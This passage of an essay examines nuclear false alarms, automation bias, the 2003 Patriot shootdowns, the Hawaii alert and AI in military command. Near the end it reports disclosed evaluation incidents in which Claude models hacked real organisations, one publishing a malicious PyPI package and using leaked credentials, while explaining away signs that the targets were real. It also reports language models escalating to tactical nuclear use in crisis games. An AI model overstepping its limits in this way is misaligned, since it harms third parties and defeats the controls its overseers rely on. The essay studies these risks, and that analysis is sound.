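If there are ten false alarms a year and officers act on 1 in 10,000 of them, they respond by mistake once in 1,000 years. Better equipment might cut the false alarms to one a year. If officers then act on 1 in 500, they respond by mistake once in 500 years, which is twice the original danger. If they act on 1 in 2,000, the danger is half what it was originally.

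Danger therefore rises only if the chance of acting on each false alarm grows faster than the number of false alarms shrinks. Where people already act on a large share of false alarms, that chance has little room to grow. Someone who acts on one false alarm in ten can become at most ten times as likely to act, so reducing false alarms more than tenfold must reduce the danger. A large improvement in reliability can increase the danger only where the chance of acting starts out tiny, as with a nuclear launch.

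### Why better information should not hurt

A good general objection to this worry is that a leader who knows exactly how reliable each warning system is cannot expect to do worse with the better one, because he could respond to its alarms just as he did to the old system's. He will change his response only if he expects the change to help.

This is correct, but "doing worse" here covers all the harm the leader cares about, including real attacks that he answers too late, so mistaken launches can still become more common. Take a leader who requires odds of 1,000 to 1 that an attack is real before he launches. In a crisis, the odds after an alarm from the worst system in the table are even, so he waits, and he never launches by mistake. After an alarm from the best system they are about 1,000 to 1, so he launches. The chance of a false alarm from that system over a 30-day crisis is about 1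 in 3,300, and a false alarm would now start a war. The leader is better off by his own standards, though the people his missiles are aimed at might reasonably disagree.

If an alarm does not push a well-informed leader past his threshold, better warning can add danger only in other ways. People may trust the system too much, or lose the skill to catch its errors. Sensors that seem independent may share a fault. And a government may come to rely on warning in its war plans.

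It is easy to trust a warning system too much, because nobody can measure very high reliability just by observing it. A system that gives a false alarm on one day in 5,000 has a nearly even chance of going ten years without one. An officer who believes the rate is one day in 100,000 will think an alarm on an ordinary day is 91 percent likely to mean an attack, when the right figure is about 33 percent.

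Engineers can instead calculate reliability from the parts. If one sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and another on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both should give false alarms together on one day in 100,000. But a shared fault that triggers both on one day in 10,000 would cut the probability that a joint alarm is real from 91 percent to a little under half, and years could pass before anyone noticed the fault.

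War plans probably matter most to how dangerous a false alarm is. A government that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates will not launch on a false alarm, however much it trusts its sensors. Podvig thinks a Russian move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous. It is less clear that better warning causes such a move, since the United States adopted its launch-under-attack option despite Odom's doubts about its warning system.

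Reliable sensors can also protect against false alarms, as they did at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, when satellites and radars detected no attack. If those sensors had often missed launches, the lack of detections would have been much weaker evidence that the alarms were false.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries, which combine a radar, computers and missile launchers, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. But they did well at their main job, stopping Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

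On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

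The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Several other protections had already failed. The battery did not have the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery, and the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The computer also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, because programmers had based the definition on weapons from around the world rather than on those Iraq had.

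Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of Patriot, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Iraqi air force was not flying, so there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft. This also made an anti-radiation missile unlikely, since aircraft normally launch them. The prior probability of either threat was close to zero, and neither the software nor the training accounted for this.

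Commanders then added a safeguard, which failed too. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert, describes the episode in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, the officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

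Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But two of its 11 engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A crew that thought the system was wrong only once in 20,000 times would have badly overestimated the chance that any given alarm was a real missile.

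### Lost skill

Hawley traces the shootdowns to the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent. It gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

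The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then leave the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they watch badly when almost nothing happens. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

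Trust's share of the blame is debatable. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of the identification equipment first, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault seen in many exercises. It also criticized the largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft.

The Patriot case is strong evidence that crews can trust a machine too much, but much weaker evidence that improving a machine makes it more dangerous, because Patriot's mistakes were still not rare. There had been reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and similar errors in later tests. Patriot's good record against missiles probably made its bad record with aircraft easier to overlook.

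The Air Force then overcorrected by taking away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile on their phones, radios and televisions, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken a drill for a real threat and sent the public alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, described the mistake for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. The agency had started the drill with a recording that included the word "exercise" three times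 but also said that it was not a drill. Nobody else on duty thought the threat was real, but the employee could send the alert without anyone else's approval. The supervisor was out of the room because he thought the previous shift was running the test.

A timeline in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025) shows that the head of the state's military forces contacted US Pacific Command at 8:10 to confirm there had been no launch. The correction did not reach phones until 8:45 because the agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. Meanwhile, people tried to verify the alert themselves. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a study of tweets about the alert, quotes one person asking, "Is this missile threat real?"

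Many people believed Hawaii's false missile alert partly because they already feared a North Korean attack. The alert system's record may also have made it more believable. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress that officials had sent more than 35,000 emergency alerts to phones in five years, over 33,000 of them from the National Weather Service. A good record on storm warnings is weak evidence that a missile alert is correct. Hawaii's agency could not detect a launch, and broadcasters' equipment passed on its messages automatically.

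The Hawaii alert is a good example of a trusted channel carrying a false report. It is weaker evidence about military warning, because the command with access to launch data knew within minutes that there was no missile. Fowlkes worried about the opposite effect, that this "cry of 'wolf'" would lead people to ignore a real alert.

The state responded by requiring two people to approve every alert. Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on the security of nuclear sites that such additions can help less than expected, because backups may share a fault, people may leave the work to one another, and an organization that feels safer may take more risks. If one employee starts a false alert in one drill in 1,000 and a second person stops 99 percent of them, a false alert will go out in one drill in 100,000. But if the second person approves half of them without looking, and the first becomes careless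 and makes twice as many mistakes, the rate is back to about 1 in 1,000.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer believes a false alarm, or to miss a danger the machine has not reported.

The most relevant finding comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes. People made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry, but the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy. A system that is sometimes visibly bad may keep people alert even if its average accuracy is no worse.

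Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

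Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 similar members of the public. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, perhaps because of their training, though the experiment could not prove that. It was also a survey that took about 12 minutes and earned a few bonus points, so the conditions were very different from those in a command post. The researchers add that rejecting a machine's advice can be just as harmful as trusting it too much, citing the *Vincennes*, whose crew overrode correct data from Aegis.

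The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra work, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. But many studies of automation bias may exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their real work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks.

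*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task.

Research on rare signals suggests a different error, which is failing to notice them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. An officer who has never seen an attack might similarly be slow to recognize one. But if his job is to catch the machine's mistakes, he may miss those because they are the rare signal.

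### How far this carries over to nuclear warning

There is no known case of a nuclear false alarm escalating because officers trusted a warning system with an almost perfect record. Cold War warning systems never had such a record, so their history is not a direct test of whether greater reliability makes rare false alarms more dangerous. This is also hard to test in experiments, because volunteers would have to watch a screen for thousands of days to see one false alarm.

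The Patriot crews also had about a minute to decide, poor communications and the authority to fire, which made trusting the system unusually dangerous. Many more people would have to believe a nuclear false alarm before it led to a launch, although a report of a submarine attack might leave them almost as little time.

A more realistic concern is that officers would lose practice. In 1980, American officers reviewed harmless detections every day. Filtering these out would have saved work, but when the next strange one appeared, officers would have had less experience in dismissing them.

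On balance, there is very little reason to keep a bad warning system. A government that improves its sensors, keeps its old war plans and goes on training people to question alarms should be safer. The danger is that the government will treat the better sensors as a reason to allow less time for a decision or to cut the training.

Some remedies are fairly easy to adopt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI system's advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Officers cannot judge an alarm before it arrives, but they could write down in advance how likely they think an attack is and what the other sensors should show if one comes. Hawley wants crews to practice on hard cases that teach them when the system fails, instead of the rote drills that Army training relied on before 2003.

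Such practice requires realistic fake attacks, which can themselves cause false alarms, as in the Soviet radar alarm of January 1978, the NORAD alarm of 1979 and the Hawaii alert. McGinnis recommended that emergency agencies run their tests on a closed system.

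## Artificial intelligence in warning and command systems, 2018 to 2026

In June 2026 Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its first policy on autonomous weapons, and Michael Depp reviewed how far AI had entered nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they thought nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with one exception being the protection of nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, had sounded keener in March, calling AI "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The two accounts are compatible because the commander was talking about the analysis of large streams of data, but a President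 facing an alarm would depend on that kind of analysis.

### From sensor data to advice

AI can be used at four points in warning and command systems: sorting sensor data, combining reports from different sources, predicting what an adversary will do, and advising commanders.

Warning computers have long compared new heat signatures with those of known missiles. A machine-learning program does something similar, but learns its rules from examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Such a program would probably have prevented the errors at Moorestown and Laredo in October 1962, when operators mistook satellites for missiles, but it could easily have repeated the Soviet error of September 1983. If its designers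 had not foreseen reflections from high clouds, they would not have trained it on examples of them, and it might have assigned the bright patches to the most similar category in its training data.

Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors. That would not have helped in June 1980, when the sensors were fine and the fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. A program checking those messages could have caught the stray 2s, but so could the ordinary error check that NORAD added afterwards.

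The Pentagon now wants software that does much more than sort. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is meant to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and deliver a result within five seconds, or ideally two. It must also show a confidence level and where its data came from. A reliable source label would have prevented NORAD's mistake over Laredo, when its staff thought a call from Laredo came from the better radar at Moorestown.

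Data fusion could also have repeated the error made near Kamchatka in 1983, when Soviet plotters merged the tracks of an American spy plane and a Korean airliner into one. And it could have made the false alarm of November 1979 much worse. Officers recognized that alarm as false by comparing NORAD's display with satellite and radar data that reached them separately, which they could not have done if one program had combined all the data before anyone saw it.

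Mixing intelligence reports with sensor data can also lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of an attack on an ordinary day are 1 to 10,000, a crisis multiplies them by 50, and a sensor alarm multiplies them by 100. The correct odds are then 1 to 2. If the program has already counted the crisis, and an officer who doesn't know this counts it again, he will get odds of 25 to 1 in favor of an attack. Displaying the sensor evidence separately would avoid this.

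Prediction is harder because no nuclear power has ever launched a mass attack on another, so a program that learns from examples would have none to study. It could learn what normal activity looks like, which would have helped with the KGB's RYaN project, where officers reported blood drives and newspaper stories as signs of war. But a program built to flag anything unusual would probably have flagged NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, because NATO had changed its procedures and message formats that year. This might have worsened the Soviet misreading of the exercise.

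*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to speed up planning. A good adviser might have prevented the shootdown of Iran Air 655 by interrupting Captain Rogers to tell him that the plane was climbing, as Aegis's altitude data already showed. More options would not have helped General Minter during Able Archer, because he lacked evidence.

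### Promises to keep humans in control

Four of the nuclear powers have publicly promised that people will stay in control, though in different words.

| Date | Who | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, through political control "at all times" |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
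| October 2022 | United States | The same, for a President's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The word "informing" in the joint statement and the American one extends them to the evidence as well as the decision. The Biden-Xi statement, made in Lima, covers only the decision. A program could detect an attack, judge it to be real and draw up the options, and both countries would still be complying with it as long as a leader gave the order.

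Such a leader might have little evidence to judge by. Nobody in a command post can see a missile, so the decision depends on what the screens show and whether anyone can check it another way. The officers of 1979 had direct sensor lines, and Petrov's crew had pictures that did not pass through the computer. Without something similar, a President would be free to refuse but would have no particular reason to. Rivera and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people who come to rely on a program's advice may carry it out "with minimal deliberation", which in effect leaves the decision to the program. Automation bias would make this worse, but even an officer free of it cannot check a conclusion without other evidence.

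Readers may also not know that AI contributed to an analysis. In *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, Walker (2026) relays a report about an intelligence analysis that a person had written using false claims from an AI model. The claim that this nearly caused a war is second-hand and deserves caution. But the way the error spread is plausible, and a reader who sees a human name on an analysis has less reason to ask where its facts came from.

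Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that replacing people in a chain of command also removes their independent judgment. In the mid-1970s, about thirty Soviet command centers received a mistaken alert order, and only one was fooled. Crews who judge independently would almost never all be fooled at once. If thirty copies of one program replaced them, each with a 29 in 30 chance of recognizing the error, a mistaken order would fool the program only one time in 30, but it would then probably fool every copy.

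States have made little progress on turning the promises into rules. A declaration on military AI that Washington launched in February 2023 included the nuclear commitment, but the version other countries endorsed that November left it out. Congress passed a law in December 2024 stating that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China "a valuable first step", but it did not include Russia. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026, as Kimball notes. In September, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued in November that states should agree on practical safeguards to give the principle some meaning.

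An obvious safeguard would be to keep at least one feed of sensor data that no AI has processed, and to train officers to read it. This would slow warning somewhat, and raw data can be hard to interpret, but it would preserve the check that worked in 1979.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi reports that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence software, to help choose targets. O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

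Its contribution to this strike is disputed. O'Connor describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes similar conclusions to a Pentagon investigation, but also includes Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The inquiry began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were demanding its results by July. The Pentagon had not published any findings by 26 November.

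In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both could be true, which would show that a human decision guarantees little. If the person approving the strike saw only an old record that described the site as military, the approval added no new check.

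Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. At half an hour per target, the checks would take 500 hours, which about 63 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. If nobody had time to check, that was partly because of a staffing decision. More analysts would not have helped, though, if they all used the same old images.

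The Minab strike resembles the shooting down of the airliners, because people misidentified something that was really there. It was not a false alarm, since nobody had reported an attack. But at Minab the Americans were choosing when to attack, and waiting a few hours before striking one building would probably have done them little harm.

### Flash war

Scharre's best-known argument concerns a conflict too fast for anyone to check anything. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. In a 2018 article excerpted by CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where he works, Scharre pointed out that regulators had installed circuit breakers to halt trading in such cases, "but battlefields lack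 these fail-safes". He feared a "flash war" that would work in much the same way:

1. Each side lets its systems respond without asking, because it expects to lose if it waits for people and the other side does not.
2. One system misreads something, or behaves in a way its designers did not expect.
3. The other side's system responds as designed, and the first treats this as an attack.
4. The exchange escalates before a commander on either side knows that it has begun.

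Scharre put the same worry to 80,000 Hours in a later interview, noting that people cannot intervene in milliseconds.

An exchange, like a spiral of alerts, dies out if each side reacts less strongly than the other just did, whether each step takes a day or a second. Speed matters when the reactions grow stronger. If each response is 10 percent stronger than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as strong as the original act, and the hundredth nearly 14,000 times. In October 1962 a hundred responses would have taken weeks, giving Kennedy and Khrushchev plenty of chances to stop, but two automated systems could get through them in minutes.

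There are several good objections to the idea of a flash war. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, so only some kinds of conflict, such as cyberattack, jamming and air defense, can run at the speed of a stock market. Commanders also dislike weapons they cannot control, and after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the Air Force took away too much of the system's authority to fire. Finally, a flash war between drones would not become a nuclear war unless somebody ordered one, and the promises of human control are meant to ensure that a person makes that decision.

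Given these objections, an automatic nuclear war is unlikely, but a skirmish started by automated systems is harder to rule out. It could leave two governments expecting the worst, and the next ambiguous missile warning would then arrive in a crisis that no one had chosen. In a war game that RAND published in 2020, the speed of automated systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, though a single game shows only that this could happen. There has been a real case of a false missile warning during a conflict. In 2003 a Patriot battery fired at a missile that did not exist and destroyed an American aircraft. The incident did not escalate because the aircraft was American.

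Governments might also automate on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no frightened leader can call off the retaliation, but then nobody could call it off after a false alarm.

### Language models in crisis games

Experiments with language models, the technology behind chatbots, give some evidence of how AI systems behave in a simulated crisis. In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues used copies of one model to run eight imaginary countries, which chose from a list of actions over 14 simulated days. They tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, starting with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular conflict.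 All five models showed some escalation, which was often hard to predict, and some built up arms even in the scenario without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most extreme of the five models.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a simpler contest between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another, with 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when losing badly. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline, which is worrying because anyone seeking advice during a missile alarm would also face a deadline.

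Payne also built accidents into the rules, so that an action was sometimes more severe than the model had chosen. This happened in 86 percent of the games. These accidents are the closest the experiments come to a Cold War near miss, but each is a real act of force that looks deliberate, whereas a false alarm is a warning of an act that never happened.

Neither experiment shows that people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

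Games like these can show that a model is capable of escalating, and that a deadline or a change of wording makes it more likely to. They cannot show how often a model would escalate in a real crisis. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, and their mistakes had no real casualties. Games with human players have the same problem. The 95 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 games. Even if those were a random sample of possible games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 percent to nearly 100 percent. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

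The games also leave out the most important decision in 1979, 1980 and 1983: whether to believe the alarm. Researchers could test how a model makes this decision fairly easily by giving it the same ambiguous warning many times, in calm conditions and in a crisis, with and without a second sensor. Since they would know the correct odds in each case, they could see whether the model revised its estimate sensibly or raised the probability of an attack more than the evidence justified.

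## Where the comparison with advanced AI holds and where it breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. The near misses are most relevant to the claim that a technical failure and a conflict can together cause a catastrophe that neither would cause alone.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a scenario in which rival militaries fear a surprise attack and gradually let AI systems retaliate without human approval, until a single false alarm sets off a flash war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but that AI will probably make people more likely to start a war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines.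 This second scenario is closer to the Cold War cases, in which faulty machines gave wrong information to people who still had to decide what to do.

In his work on arms control for military AI, Matthijs Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to normal accidents and calls assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds that having an enemy creates more ways to fail. Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but militaries hide their software from each other and feed each other false data.

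Critics think the comparison is misleading. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI is much harder to contain because tens of firms and countries are developing it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) says the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. These are good objections to copying nuclear treaties, but they are much weaker against the claim about accidents, which could be true even if nuclear treaties were a useless model for AI.

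The lesson for AI also depends on which account of the September 1983 false alarm is used. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear counterstrike, and that one would probably have followed if Petrov had passed on the warning. Scharre is more cautious and says we can only surmise what would have happened. Several command centers stood above Petrov's, so replacing him alone with a machine would probably not have caused a war, though replacing everyone above him as well might have. Compared with the popular story, the documented history therefore gives less support for relying on a single person in the loop and more for keeping several separate checks between an alarm and a weapon.

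### Real systems treated as a simulation

In 1979, part of a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Something like the reverse happened in tests that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in 2026. In these hacking exercises, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

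Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and analyzed the first three in detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real computers installed the package, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

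| | NORAD, November 1979 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What was real | Nothing on the display | The internet and the computers on it |
| First interpretation | Possibly a real attack | A simulation |
| Evidence against it | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles | Most of the responses looked like those of real systems |
| What ended the episode | Officers compared the display with sensor data | The session timed out |

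Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each response from the run in isolation, the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning about 1 percent of the time.

The AI's instructions did give it good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the odds were initially 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign of a real system was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would have brought the odds to about even, and the AI took nearly 1,900 actions in the run.

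But a wrong belief may not have been the main problem. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real and re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

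In another test, the model estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, even a 1 percent chance is about enough to justify stopping.

The comparison with 1979 is less exact here. NORAD's officers were trying to find out whether the attack was real, and their response depended on the answer. Mythos 5's conclusion about whether its situation was real often made little difference to what it did. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then stopped its attack when it identified the internet as real. That may have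 been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

The incidents strengthen the technical half of the claim, because they show AI systems doing real harm while explaining away the evidence. They provide no evidence about the political half, because they involved no conflict between governments. Anthropic had also told the models to hack and had run them without the safeguards used in its released products. It found no evidence that the models tried to conceal anything or had aims beyond the assigned task.

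An AI can also take unauthorized actions without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions.

### Haste, misreading and secrecy

Rivalry can make people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because they believe they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. Their reasoning, like that of a leader convinced that nuclear war is coming anyway, depends on the forecast being right.

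The Cold War supports the more modest point that people skip checks when they are in a hurry. The crews who readied the Malmstrom missiles in 1962 skipped checks, and the Air Force put the Moorestown radar on watch before a second radar could check it. But NORAD had no separate test computer in 1979 because of money rather than haste.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes another failure that had little to do with haste. In 1991 a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix, but they had not made it a priority because they assumed that no crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The study attributes the failure to a development process that lets soldiers comment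 on software only when it is too late to change much. Slowing an AI race would give developers more time to check their systems, but they might still not ask the right people what to check.

A rival could also mistake an AI accident for an attack. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes "catalytic escalation", in which a third party sets off a war between two countries by interfering with the nuclear command systems of one of them. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If Mythos 5 had broken into a foreign military network, its defenders would have seen an intrusion traceable to an American company. The US government could have explained that an exercise had gone wrong, but the defenders might not have believed it, since an attacker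 might give the same explanation.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Such an agreement could specify in advance what evidence each side would hand over after an accident, such as the AI agent's instructions and a record of its actions. This similarity supports the combined claim most directly, though nobody is known to have mistaken any of the Claude incidents for a government attack.

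The comparison is less certain when it comes to secrecy. The official reports on the emergency radars of 1962 recorded no serious false warnings, but Scott Sagan found some in log books decades later. Anthropic, by contrast, published its first account within days or weeks of finding the incidents, later released the Mythos 5 transcript, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff.

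Anthropic's public account still needed correcting. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Because the first account was public, the correction was too. A military that had the same accident with a classified system would have much less reason to publish anything, so the Cold War's lesson about secrecy applies more to military AI than to commercial AI.

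### When the model persuades its monitor

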